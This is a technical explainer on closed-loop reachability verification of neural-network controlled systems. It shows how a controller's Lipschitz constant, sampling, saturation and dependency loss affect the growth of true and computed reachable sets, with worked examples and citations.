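# How the Lipschitz constant of a neural-network controller inflates reachable sets in closed-loop verification

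## What is a verifier computing, and what does a Lipschitz constant measure?

In a neural-network controlled system, a neural network uses the current state of a physical process, such as a car or a pendulum on a cart, to compute the control input. Engineers often use reachability analysis to prove that such a system is safe. A program called a verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach within a given time, then checks whether the set contains any state the system must avoid. The size of the set depends heavily on how sharply the network's output responds to small changes in its input, which the Lipschitz constant measures.

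Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019) describe a typical case in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*. They trained a network to steer a simulated car along a corridor, past a square obstacle and into a target region. They then retrained it into a second network of the same architecture, which imitates the first but has a smaller Lipschitz constant. In simulations from random starting points, both networks appeared to succeed, although the second turned more slowly and passed closer to the obstacle. For the second network, with constant 13.1, the verifier ReachNN proved that the car is inside the target region at the 40th control step and never touches a wall. For the original network, with constant 244.3, the computed set grew until it overlapped the forbidden region at step 15, and ReachNN returned "Unknown" after 13 hours.

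### The plant and its controller

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers (for the car, two coordinates and a heading angle θ), and a differential equation x′ = f(x, u) gives how fast the state changes under a control input u. The car moves at a fixed speed of 1, so its coordinates change at the rates cos θ and sin θ. Its heading changes at the rate u, the steering input, which lies between −1 and 1.

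The controller is a neural network κ that maps a state to a control input. At each sampling time iδ, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it computes u = κ(x(iδ)). The input then stays constant for δ seconds, a period called a control step, while the plant follows its differential equation ẋ = f(x, u). Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, require f to be Lipschitz continuous in x and continuous in u, which guarantees exactly one trajectory from each starting state. They also point out that the controller changes the dynamics but not the state itself. Even a controller with a large Lipschitz constant therefore cannot make the state jump, though it can send two nearby states along different trajectories.

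A verification problem adds an initial set X₀, a time horizon T, a target set and an avoid set. The reach-avoid property holds if every trajectory starting in X₀ reaches the target within the horizon and none enters the avoid set. In the car example, X₀ is a box 0.1 wide in each coordinate and in the heading, and the target is a square with sides of 0.75 that the car may enter at any angle.

### The standard loop

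The true reachable set at time t is the set of all states the system can occupy at t after starting in X₀. No general method can compute it. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that whether a system ever reaches a given target is undecidable, even for a plant that just copies the control input into the next state. Their proof constructs a small network, with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, that executes one instruction of a primitive computer on each pass. An algorithm that decided reachability could therefore decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do.

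That theorem concerns an unlimited number of steps. Verifiers work to a fixed horizon, but exact computation is hardly more practical there. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes even a single exact step as intractable in general for nonlinear plants with network controllers. For piecewise-linear plants in discrete time, with controllers built from ReLU units (which output max(0, y)), the reachable set can be computed exactly as a union of polytopes, but the number of polytopes may grow exponentially (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021, *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*).

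Verifiers therefore settle for an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true reachable set and is usually larger. Huang and colleagues write the procedure as a loop over control steps, starting from X₀:

1. Compute a set Uᵢ that contains κ(x) for every state x in the current set Xᵢ.
2. Integrate the plant from all states in Xᵢ under all inputs in Uᵢ. This yields a series of sets, each covering everything the plant can do during one short slice of the control step.
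3. Evaluate the last of these sets at the end of the control step, call the result Xᵢ₊₁, and return to the first instruction.

The flowpipe is the whole sequence of sets from time zero to the horizon, though Huang and colleagues use the word for each single set. If Xᵢ contains every state the system can be in at time iδ, and neither the enclosure of the network nor the integration leaves out any possible value, then Xᵢ₊₁ contains every state the system can be in one control step later.

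Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, still use this loop of bounding the network and propagating the plant, but run it on graphics processors. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call such tools propagative and contrast them with combinatorial tools, which encode plant and network together as one large optimisation problem. They judge that combinatorial tools fail to scale to large networks and that propagative tools lose too much precision. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, attributes the difficulty to the network's outputs influencing its own next inputs, so that any slack in Uᵢ enlarges the next set the network has to process.

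The crudest form of Uᵢ is an interval that covers all the controller's outputs, which discards the information about which state produces which control input. A better form is a simple function of the state, such as a polynomial P(x), plus an interval [−ε, ε] wide enough that κ(x) always lies in P(x) + [−ε, ε]. The width of this interval is the controller error.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval remainder, which together enclose a function over a region. Schilling and colleagues give a one-variable example with the polynomial −0.5x² + 3x for x between −1 and 1 and the remainder [−0.1, 0.1]. A function enclosed by this model must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = 0, and between 2.4 and 2.6 at x = 1. A plain interval covering the same model would have to run from −3.6 to 2.6, a width of 6.2, while the Taylor model's bounds are only 0.2 apart at any particular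 x.

In a flowpipe, x is the starting state and a second variable, t, is time. Schilling and colleagues continue their example with (−0.5x² + 2x)t + x, which equals x at t = 0 and the earlier polynomial at t = 1. One formula and one remainder cover the motion from every starting state throughout the interval.

The remainder must contain the polynomial's entire error, and a tool must prove that it does. Shen and Chou describe the usual test, which is based on Picard iteration. Each round of the iteration substitutes a candidate solution into the right-hand side of the differential equation and integrates to get an improved candidate. The tool guesses a remainder and runs one round with it. If the resulting remainder fits inside the guess, the guess is valid and further rounds can shrink it. Otherwise, the tool enlarges the guess and tries again.

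For the plant x′ = x with a starting state x₀ between −1 and 1, a time slice of 0.1, and the polynomial x₀(1 + t), a guessed remainder of ±0.001 comes back as ±0.0051. That is wider than the guess, so the guess fails. A guess of ±0.01 comes back as ±0.006 and passes. The polynomial's largest actual error is about 0.0052, which is within that bound. Some guess always passes for this linear plant, but there may be none that passes for a strongly nonlinear plant and a wide set of states.

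### Why a safe system may get no answer

Because the flowpipe is an over-approximation, it contains every state the system can reach. If it stays clear of the avoid set, so does the system. If it touches the avoid set, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the system never visits. Proving failure requires stronger evidence, such as a simulated trajectory that enters the avoid set or a set in the flowpipe that lies entirely within it.

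The second version of the ReachNN tool follows this logic (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *ReachNN*). It returns "Yes" when the computed set at some moment lies entirely inside the target and no part of the flowpipe up to then meets the avoid set. It returns "Unknown" when the computed set overlaps the target without fitting inside it, and Fan and colleagues attribute many of these results to a large over-approximation. The run can also end early because the flowpipe has grown too large for the underlying integration software to continue. Engineers call this growth blowup when it stops the tool or leaves it unable to decide the property. Blowup was common in early attempts to couple network analysis with existing reachability software, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

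The test for reaching the target is also stricter than the definition that Akinwande and colleagues use. Under the definition, each starting state may reach the target at its own time, but the test gives a "Yes" only if the whole computed set is inside the target at a single moment. A system whose trajectories pass through a small target one after another would satisfy the definition but fail the test, even if the verifier could compute the true reachable set exactly.

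Simulation does not settle whether the steep car controller is safe. Its sampled trajectories all behaved well, but they covered only finitely many points of a continuous initial set. The verifier's result of "unknown" is consistent with both a safe car and a rare collision that the sampling missed.

### A bound on slope

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the controller κ over a region if, for any two states x and z in that region,

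‖κ(x) − κ(z)‖ ≤ L ‖x − z‖.

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a function of one variable, this bounds the slope. If lines with slopes L and −L pass through any point of the graph, the rest of the graph must stay between them, in the two wedges that open to the left and right. The graph can have many kinks, as a ReLU network's does, without violating the bound.

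The Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply the car's steering input can change with the state. The input also always stays between −1 and 1, so it can't differ by more than 2 between any two states, however steep the network is. With L = 13.1, the inputs at two starting states 0.1 apart can differ by at most 1.31, which is a tighter limit than 2. With L = 244.3, the same calculation gives 24.4, twelve times the largest possible difference, so the constant adds no information at that distance. It constrains the steering only for states less than about 0.008 apart. The value of L also depends on units (measuring position in centimetres instead of metres divides the slope with respect to position by a hundred), so comparing the constants of controllers for different plants means little.

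A Lipschitz constant is global if it holds over the whole state space and local if it holds over a stated region. A local constant can be much smaller. The function tanh(10x) has slope 10 at zero, so its global constant is 10, but a local constant of 0.002 suffices between x = 0.5 and x = 1. Within one control step, a verifier needs to analyse the network only over the current set Xᵢ, and a small Xᵢ may lie well away from where the network is steepest.

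Any number larger than a valid Lipschitz constant is also valid. The true constant is the smallest valid one. Finding it for a neural network is NP-hard, as *Lipschitz Continuity Guided Knowledge Distillation* (2021) mentions, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Tools therefore compute a Lipschitz bound, a number guaranteed to be at least as large as the true constant. The simplest bound multiplies one factor per layer and can be very loose. For example, a network that feeds its input x into two identical ReLU units and subtracts one result from the other always outputs zero, so its true constant is zero. Each of its two layers still contributes a factor of √2, which makes the bound 2. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) developed a method based on convex optimisation because earlier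 estimates were either inaccurate or slow on larger networks.

The figures 13.1 and 244.3 for the two car controllers are layer-by-layer bounds of this kind. The retraining that separated them lowered the bound itself, so the true constants may be closer together than these bounds are. Huang and colleagues report a similar pair of controllers for a pendulum on a cart, with bounds of 874.5 and 14.7. The two behaved comparably in simulation, and again the flowpipe blew up only for the one with the larger bound. They acknowledge that both numbers are upper bounds, but use them as a proxy for the difference between the true constants because the same method produced both. Since the ratio is almost sixty to one, it is reasonable to rank the networks this way, but the bounds are a weaker measure of how much the constants differ, because the network with the larger bound has five layers and the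 other has three, and a product of layer factors tends to become looser with depth.

A blowup under a steep controller can therefore have two causes. The network may actually drive neighbouring trajectories apart, in which case even a perfect verifier would compute a large set. Or the trajectories may stay close together while the verifier adds more and more states that the system never reaches. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether a larger Lipschitz constant makes the true reachable set grow, whether it makes the verifier's own error grow, and which of these effects causes a particular proof to fail.

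## Does a steeper controller make the true reachable set grow faster?

A steeper controller can make the true reachable set grow faster, but it can also make the set shrink faster. The Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly two neighbouring trajectories can separate, but it does not determine whether they separate.

### An upper limit on growth

Two trajectories that start at different points of the initial set X₀ are a distance d(t) apart at time t. The largest d(t) over all pairs of starting points is the diameter of the true reachable set at time t, so a bound on d(t) that holds for every pair also bounds the diameter.

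Suppose that f, the right-hand side of the plant's differential equation, has Lipschitz constant Lx with respect to the state and Lu with respect to the control input. Suppose also, for the moment, that the controller updates its output continuously. When the states are a distance d apart, the control inputs differ by at most L·d, so the distance grows at a rate of at most

d′ ≤ Lx·d + Lu·L·d = (Lx + Lu·L)·d.

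Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the rate into a limit on the distance. If a quantity never grows faster than c times its current value, it never exceeds exp(ct) times its starting value. Hence

d(t) ≤ exp((Lx + Lu·L)·t)·d(0).

The Lipschitz constant appears in the exponent, so the limit rises very quickly with steepness.

With a sampled controller, the difference between the two inputs stays at its initial value, which is at most L·d(0), for the whole control step. The rate becomes d′ ≤ Lx·d + Lu·L·d(0), and integrating it over the step gives

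d(δ) ≤ [exp(Lx·δ) + (Lu·L/Lx)·(exp(Lx·δ) − 1)]·d(0).

The first term in the brackets is the growth the plant can produce alone, and the second is the growth the differing inputs can add. (If Lx is zero, the brackets contain 1 + Lu·L·δ.) Within a step, the limit on growth increases only linearly with L, but the same factor applies at every step, so the limit after n steps is its nth power. With Lx = Lu = 1, L = 5 and δ = 0.1, the factor per step is 1.631. With continuous feedback, the limit over the same tenth of a second is 1.822, because the inputs can move further apart as the states do.

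In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) use an argument of this kind to prove that the closed loop is Lipschitz in its initial state if the plant and the network are both Lipschitz continuous. That is, for every time t there is a constant C such that two trajectories starting a distance d(0) apart are at most C·d(0) apart at t. The proof unrolls the loop into alternating copies of the network and the plant. Within one control step, it splits the difference between the two trajectories' rates of change into a part due to their different states and a part due to their different inputs, then applies Grönwall's inequality. Repeating this for each step gives the constant for the whole horizon.

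Their factor per step is (1 + Lu·L·δ)·exp(Lx·δ), or 1.658 for the numbers above. It is slightly larger than 1.631 because it treats the inputs' entire contribution as if the plant amplified it for the full step, including the part that arises only at the end. The difference does not affect the theorem, which requires only that some constant exists. The theorem guarantees that shrinking the initial set far enough will make the true reachable set at a fixed time as small as desired, even under a very steep network. The smallest valid constant may be far below the one in the proof.

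### A steep controller that shrinks the set

The plant x′ = x + u, which has a single state variable, shows how large that gap can be. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by about 10.5% every tenth of a second. The controller u = −Kx, a network with one linear neuron, pushes the state back towards zero and has Lipschitz constant K.

With a constant input u, the state after one control step is exp(δ)·x(0) + (exp(δ) − 1)·u. Substituting u = −K·x(0) and δ = 0.1 gives

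x(δ) = (1.105 − 0.105K)·x(0).

The Lipschitz limit for the same loop is 1.105 + 0.105K. The two expressions differ only in a sign, but as K increases from zero, the limit grows while the other expression shrinks. The table compares the actual change in the true set's width with the change the limit allows.

| K | True factor per step | Limit per step | True factor after ten steps | Limit after ten steps |
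|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.210 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.579 | 1.631 | 0.004 | 133 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 2.157 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2,180 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 3.209 | 0.98 | 116,000 |
| 25 | 1.524 | 3.734 | 68 | 528,000 |

At K = 5, an initial interval from −0.1 to 0.1 shrinks to about ±0.0004 in one second, while the limit allows ±13.3. A verifier that computed the controller's outputs as a plain interval, without tracking which state produced which output, would produce intervals like those in the growing column, even if its bounds on the network were exact.

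The limit is still the best one that can be computed from Lx, Lu and L alone. The controller u = +5x has the same Lipschitz constant as u = −5x, but it makes the distance between two states grow by a factor of exactly 1.631 per step. Any bound computed from those three constants must hold for both controllers. The plant's constant doesn't depend on sign either. Both x′ = x and x′ = −x have Lx = 1, although the distances between trajectories grow under the first and decay under the second.

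The middle rows of the table also show how K affects the true reachable set. At K = 1, the feedback exactly cancels the plant's own growth. Raising K further shrinks the set faster until, at K ≈ 10.5, a single step sends every state to zero. Beyond that value, each step carries the state past zero, but the set still shrinks up to K ≈ 20 because the state lands closer to zero than it started. Above 20, the state lands farther from zero than it started, so a larger Lipschitz constant does enlarge the true reachable set. At K = 25, the set is 68 times wider after one second, although the limit still overstates this growth by a factor of almost eight thousand.

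Sampling causes this overshoot. Under continuous feedback the loop would be x′ = (1 − K)x, and the set would shrink for every K above 1, with larger K shrinking it faster. A sampled controller holds its input constant until the next sample, even as the state approaches zero and passes it. The set then shrinks only for gains below (exp(δ) + 1)/(exp(δ) − 1), which is close to 2/δ when the step δ is short. This limit is about 200 at δ = 0.01 and about 4.1 at δ = 0.5. With K = 5, the set therefore shrinks when the controller samples ten times a second, but widens by a factor of 1.59 per step when it samples twice a second.

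### A steep controller that stretches the set

The controller u = tanh(ax), for example, drives neighbouring states of the plant x′ = u apart. The function tanh, a common activation function in neural networks, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The controller's Lipschitz constant is a, its slope at zero. A state slightly above zero receives a positive input and moves up, while a state slightly below zero moves down.

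If the initial set is the interval [−0.01, 0.01] and δ = 0.1, the upper edge of the true set after one step is at 0.01 + 0.1·tanh(0.01a). With a = 1, the edge is at 0.011. With a = 100, it is at 0.086, more than eight times its starting value, and no verifier could correctly report a smaller set.

At x = 0.086 the controller is saturated, meaning its output is almost exactly 1, its largest possible value. From the second step onwards the true set therefore expands only linearly. Its edge moves by 0.1 per step and is at 0.99 after ten steps. The Lipschitz limit for a = 100 is a factor of 11 per step, which would put the edge at about 260 million after ten steps. A steeper controller would change little, because even an infinitely steep one moves the edge only to 0.11 in the first step.

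Growth also depends on where the set starts. From the interval [0.5, 0.52], the same controller with a = 100 outputs almost exactly 1 for every state, so the interval moves up by 0.1 per step and its width stays at 0.02. Only the local Lipschitz constant, which is practically zero here, reflects this lack of growth.

Reversing the sign to u = −tanh(100x) combines steepness, sampling and saturation. The feedback now points towards zero, but its slope there is five times 2/δ, the value at which overshoot begins. From [−0.01, 0.01], the true set widens to ±0.066 in one step and ±0.077 in two, and never grows beyond that. States far enough from zero receive the full input of size 1 and move back by 0.1, and none of them lands more than 0.077 away on the other side. A long simulation would show the state jumping within a narrow band, while the Lipschitz limit would keep growing by a factor of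 11 at every step.

Saturation also caps the growth for the car that Fan and colleagues steered along a corridor. Whatever the network, the car's speed and steering limits allow two trajectories to separate by at most 2 units per second in either coordinate and 2 radians per second in heading. For the gentler controller, whose Lipschitz bound is 13.1, Grönwall's inequality with Lx = Lu = 1 allows growth by a factor of exp(14.1), or about 1.3 million, in one second, yet ReachNN verified that the car was safe. The Grönwall bound is so far above the physical limit for both controllers that it cannot by itself explain why one proof succeeded and the other failed. The physical limit does not prove safety either, since a set that widened by 2 units per second would soon fill the corridor.

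### A growth rate that keeps the sign

Predicting whether a set shrinks requires a measure of growth that can be negative, such as the logarithmic norm, also called the matrix measure. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced it independently in the late 1950s, according to *Contraction analysis of switched systems* (2011).

Suppose that a small difference ε between two trajectories evolves as ε′ = Aε for some matrix A. After a short time h, the difference has become approximately (I + hA)ε, where I is the identity matrix. The norm ‖I + hA‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any vector. Subtracting 1 and dividing by h converts the factor into a rate, and the logarithmic norm is the limit of that rate as h shrinks to zero:

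μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h → 0 from above.

If A is a single number a, its logarithmic norm μ(a) is a, while its ordinary norm is |a|. For the plant x′ = x + u under continuous feedback u = −5x, the logarithmic norm is 1 − 5 = −4, and trajectories approach each other as exp(−4t). The Lipschitz bound is the sum of the absolute values of the same two terms, 1 + 5 = 6. For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, the symmetric part of A.

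A nonlinear loop has a different matrix at every state, namely the Jacobian, which lists the partial derivatives of the closed-loop right-hand side. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, set out the standard result. If μ of the Jacobian is at most c everywhere in a convex region, then any two trajectories that stay in the region satisfy

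d(t) ≤ exp(ct)·d(0).

The rate c may be positive, zero or negative. When it is negative, the system is contracting, and every reachable set inside the region eventually becomes small. The formula has the same form as the Grönwall bound because its proof uses the same inequality, with a signed rate in place of Lx + Lu·L.

ReLU networks have kinks where no Jacobian exists. *Stochastic Logarithmic Lipschitz Constants* (2021) describes an extension of the logarithmic norm from matrices to arbitrary functions, which compares pairs of states instead of taking derivatives. For a function of one variable, the extended norm is the largest signed slope between any two points on its graph, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute slope. For u = −tanh(100x), the signed slopes lie between −100 and 0, so under continuous feedback the distance between two states of the plant x′ = u never grows.

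In more than one dimension, the answer also depends on how distance is measured. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, whose acceleration is the control input u = −100p − 20v. This controller has a Lipschitz constant L of 102 and brings the cart smoothly to rest at zero. But a cart that starts at rest at p = 1 first has to accelerate, and its velocity reaches −3.7 after a tenth of a second. A set of carts that start at rest with positions spanning one unit therefore spans 3.7 units of velocity at that moment, before shrinking toward zero. With the gentler controller u = −25p − 10v, for which L is 27, the velocity span peaks at 1.8. Steepness thus enlarges the true set even though the feedback acts in the right direction and has no sampling delay, but the enlargement is temporary, and the peak only doubles while L nearly quadruples.

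The Euclidean logarithmic norm for the steeper cart is about 40. It is positive because distances can grow at first. Measuring velocity in units of ten lowers the logarithmic norm to zero, so no distance grows in the rescaled coordinates. Other weightings make it negative. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) states that reweighting the norm can never take the logarithmic norm below the largest real part of the matrix's eigenvalues, which is −10 for this cart. Proving contraction therefore involves searching for a suitable norm. A set that shrinks in the chosen norm can still bulge for a while in the original coordinates.

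Failing to find a norm in which a system contracts does not prove that its reachable set expands. Harapanahalli and Coogan construct a two-variable system that does not contract in any norm, because its Jacobian has a positive growth rate at some states. Yet all its trajectories converge exponentially to particular known trajectories. They prove this by comparing each trajectory with a single known one instead of comparing all pairs.

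### What contraction theory proves for neural-network loops

The closed-loop Jacobian is the plant's own Jacobian plus the input's effect on the plant times the network's slope. In this sum, a stabilising network can cancel the plant's instability. An analysis that adds the two terms before taking the norm preserves this cancellation, but one that bounds each term separately and adds the bounds loses it, because the norm discards the sign of the feedback.

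Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove two bounds on error growth for a verifier that encloses the reachable set in a box. They write differential equations for the box's lower and upper edges, and let c be the logarithmic norm of those equations. Their main theorem shows that the box's initial width adds at most exp(c·t) times that width to the error at time t, and a further term accounts for inaccuracy in bounding the network. If c is negative, the effect of the initial width fades. They note that c is usually complicated to compute because the network has so many parameters, so they also give a simpler upper bound on it. This bound is the growth rate of the plant's box equations without the network, plus the input's largest effect times a Lipschitz constant for the network's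 bounds. For x′ = x + u with u = −5x, it equals 1 + 5 = 6, the same rate that Grönwall's inequality gives, even though the closed loop x′ = −4x contracts. The main theorem can therefore account for contraction, but the simpler bound increases with the Lipschitz constant even when a steep network stabilises the loop.

Their theorems also assume that the network updates its output continuously, although the systems they analyse sample at intervals. This assumption matters for steep controllers. With K = 25 and δ = 0.1, the continuous loop contracts at a rate of 24 per second, but the sampled loop expands by half at every step.

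For a sampled system, the right quantity is the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from one sampling time to the next. An ordinary norm is enough here, provided that the plant and feedback terms are added before the norm is taken. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) does this for linear plants in discrete time, where the next state is Ax + Bκ(x) for fixed matrices A and B. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of this whole expression in chosen directions. For the scalar plant with K = 5, the combined map has a Lipschitz constant of 0.579, while the separate constants add up to 1.631.

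Control engineers met the same problem when proving stability. Under the small-gain test, a loop is stable if the plant's gain (the largest ratio of output size to input size) times the network's gain is below one. The test cannot certify the stabilizing controller u = −5x for the plant x′ = x + u, because that plant is unstable without feedback and has no finite gain. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) attribute the conservatism of such tests to the single global gain, which discards the coupling between plant and network. Methods that keep every neuron in the analysis preserve the coupling but scale poorly. The paper's condition combines Lipschitz estimates with a matrix inequality whose size depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers. It includes the small-gain test as a special case and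 applies to linear plants with additional uncertain components.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) provide practical evidence in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that tests based on L reject good controllers. They examined networks that imitate a slower controller already known to be stable, using a power converter as their case study. Their test solves an optimisation problem over the network itself. It took more computation than an earlier test that combined the worst-case imitation error with a Lipschitz constant, but it certified a larger class of controllers.

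Other researchers verify contraction itself by training a second network to supply the contraction metric, a measure of distance that can vary from state to state, and then proving that distances shrink throughout a region. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) claims the first such verified metric for a plant, in this case a pendulum, under a neural-network controller with state feedback. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) also treats a pendulum and divides the state space into smaller pieces to complete the proof.

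Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, extended the approach to a quadrotor with ten state variables. They expressed the contraction condition as a 10 × 10 matrix and computed an interval for each entry that holds across the whole region. They then needed the largest logarithmic norm of any matrix within those intervals. Trying every combination of interval endpoints would require more than 10³⁰ checks, but a known result on interval matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Training the controller and the metric together took less than ten minutes.

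How the contraction condition is written affects whether interval arithmetic can prove it, because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated. In a one-variable example, it gives the ranges [−5.75, 1.5] and [−5, 0] for two algebraically identical expressions. Contraction requires that the value never be positive, so only the second range proves it.

These results show that a neural-network loop can contract and that software can prove it. The proofs apply to networks trained for this purpose, so they do not indicate how often an ordinary steep network contracts. The guarantee also holds only while both trajectories, and a shortest path between them, remain inside the verified region. The definition does not require trajectories to stay there, so a safety proof must show separately that they do.

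### When the constant matters

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much the controller can add to the growth of the true set, whatever the direction of the feedback. For the plant x′ = x + u with δ = 0.1, a controller with L = 0.1 can widen the true set by a factor of at most 2.99 in one second, compared with 2.72 for no control, so the controller is not the main source of growth.

A large constant is harder to interpret, because the true set's growth depends on the network's signed slope over the states the set currently contains. If the network is steep only elsewhere, L has no effect on the current step. If it is steep here and pushes states apart, the set expands until the output saturates. If it pulls states together, extra steepness helps limit the set's growth up to a slope of roughly 2/δ in the one-variable examples. Past that slope, neighbouring states are farther apart at the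 next sampling time whichever sign the slope has. An engineer can check for this by multiplying the local slope by the input's effect on the plant and by the control step. A product well above 2 is a warning of real expansion, though saturation may keep the expansion small. Below 2, the effect depends on the direction of the feedback, which cannot be determined from the Lipschitz constant.

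## How does a verifier's own error grow from one control step to the next?

At each control step, a verifier starts from a set that already includes the error from earlier steps. The closed loop stretches or shrinks that error, and the new step adds its own. The total error can therefore shrink, level off, or grow until it is much larger than the true reachable set. A short recursion shows which of these happens and how the controller's Lipschitz constant affects it.

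### The error recursion

Take the plant x′ = x + u with the controller u = −Kx and a control step of δ = 0.1. Let the computed set at the start of step k be the interval from −r(k) to r(k). Suppose the tool models the network by its correct slope plus a controller error e, so that u = −Kx + e, where e can be any number between −ε(k) and ε(k).

Over one control step the state becomes 1.105x + 0.105u. Substituting the model turns this into αx + βe, with α = 1.105 − 0.105K and β = 0.105. The expression is largest when x and e sit at the ends of their ranges with matching signs, which gives

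r(k+1) = |α| r(k) + β ε(k) + ρ(k).

The closed-loop factor α is how much one step, including feedback, multiplies a deviation in the state. The gain β is how far one unit of input moves the state during the step. The last term, ρ(k), is the integrator's error, which comes from rounding and from the parts of the plant's motion that its polynomials don't capture. This error can be almost zero for a linear plant, but for a nonlinear plant it usually increases with the width of the set.

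If ε and ρ stay constant and |α| is below one, the half-width converges to (βε + ρ)/(1 − |α|), where each step shrinks the old error by as much as it adds. If K = 5 (so α = 0.579), ε is always 0.01 and there is no integration error, the computed set settles at ±0.0025. The true set shrinks to a point, but an excess this small would rarely make a proof fail.

In practice ε changes from step to step, because the model must cover the network's output at every state in the current set. Widening the set can increase the smallest achievable error but never reduce it. A straight line that fits a curve well over a short interval fits it worse over a long one. A wider set may also include a region where the network is much steeper. For example, the output of tanh(10x) varies by less than 0.001 for x between 0.4 and 0.6, but by about 1 for x between 0 and 1, an interval only five times as wide. The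 wider set thus increases ε, and the larger ε widens the next set.

### Dependency loss

The simplest tools enclose the controller's output in an interval and pass that interval to the plant. For states between −r and r, the controller u = −Kx produces inputs between −Kr and Kr. This interval is exact, since every value in it occurs. The integration step, however, pairs every state with every input, including x = r with u = Kr, which the controller applies only at x = −r.

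In the recursion, the interval amounts to a model with slope zero and ε = Kr. The feedback disappears from α, which becomes the plant's own factor of 1.105, and all of the control input counts as error:

r(k+1) = (1.105 + 0.105K) r(k).

This is the Lipschitz limit tabulated earlier for the same loop. At K = 5 the computed set grows by 63% per step, and after ten steps it is about 31,000 times too wide. The bounds on the network and the plant are both exact, so all the excess width is dependency loss, which arises when a tool treats the control input as independent of the state.

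The loss disappears if the tool substitutes u = −5x before evaluating anything, because 1.105x + 0.105u then becomes 0.579x, in which x appears only once.

A more accurate analysis of the network does not remove this extra width. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, divide the network's input set into small boxes, bound the output by linear programming, and pass the resulting output set to a reachability routine for the plant. Smaller boxes tighten the output set, but for the scalar loop even the exact output set gives a growth factor of 1.631 if the plant routine receives it without the states that produced it.

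Sampling more often makes the computed set grow faster. With δ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the interval method's set grows by a factor of 349 in one second instead of 133, because the tool discards the link between state and input a hundred times instead of ten. A stable plant helps only if the controller's Lipschitz constant K is small. For x′ = −x + u, the interval method multiplies the half-width by 0.905 + 0.095K at each step, so the computed set shrinks only when K is below 1, which is the small-gain condition again.

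The plant's integrator can also lose dependencies. In the oldest interval method for differential equations, developed by Ramon Moore in the 1960s, each new interval is the old one plus a series of correction terms. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) points out that the enclosures always widen, because adding intervals adds their widths. For the plant x′ = −x, evaluating the terms separately makes the interval grow by at least 10.5% in a tenth of a second, while the true set shrinks by 9.5%.

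Schilling and colleagues attribute the growing error to the way sets pass between tools. A plant analyser and a network analyser usually represent sets differently, so the verifier must convert them in both directions at each control step, and converting to a plain box discards every relation between the variables. They compared their method with NNV, which treats the plant's reachability tool as a black box, using a unicycle model with four state variables. NNV's sets lost precision quickly, and the tool ran out of memory before finishing.

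### An error proportional to the width of the set

Now suppose the tool keeps the controller's slope and adds an error that is a fixed fraction c of the controller's range over the current set, so that ε = cKr. The theoretical error bound in ReachNN has this form, with the Lipschitz bound in place of K. The recursion becomes

r(k+1) = (|α| + βcK) r(k).

At K = 5, the factor is 0.579 + 0.526c. An error of a tenth of the controller's range (c = 0.1) raises it only to 0.632, so the computed set still shrinks quickly. The set starts to grow when c exceeds 0.8.

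Even a very poor model of this kind is better than an interval. With c = 1, the model allows inputs between −2Kr and 2Kr, twice the interval's range. Yet the set grows by only 10.5% per step instead of 63%, because the model still pairs positive states with mostly negative inputs and negative states with mostly positive ones. Preserving the relation between state and input can therefore matter more than bounding the input tightly.

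While α is positive, up to K ≈ 10.5, the verifier's error begins to grow at c = 1 − 1/K. A steeper controller leaves more room for error in this range because it contracts the true set more strongly. Above this range, the controller overshoots, so |α| rises again and the room for error shrinks toward zero. Growth begins at c = 0.33 when K = 15 and at c = 0.05 when K = 19, so a controller can bring every trajectory to zero and still leave a verifier almost no margin for error in proving that it does.

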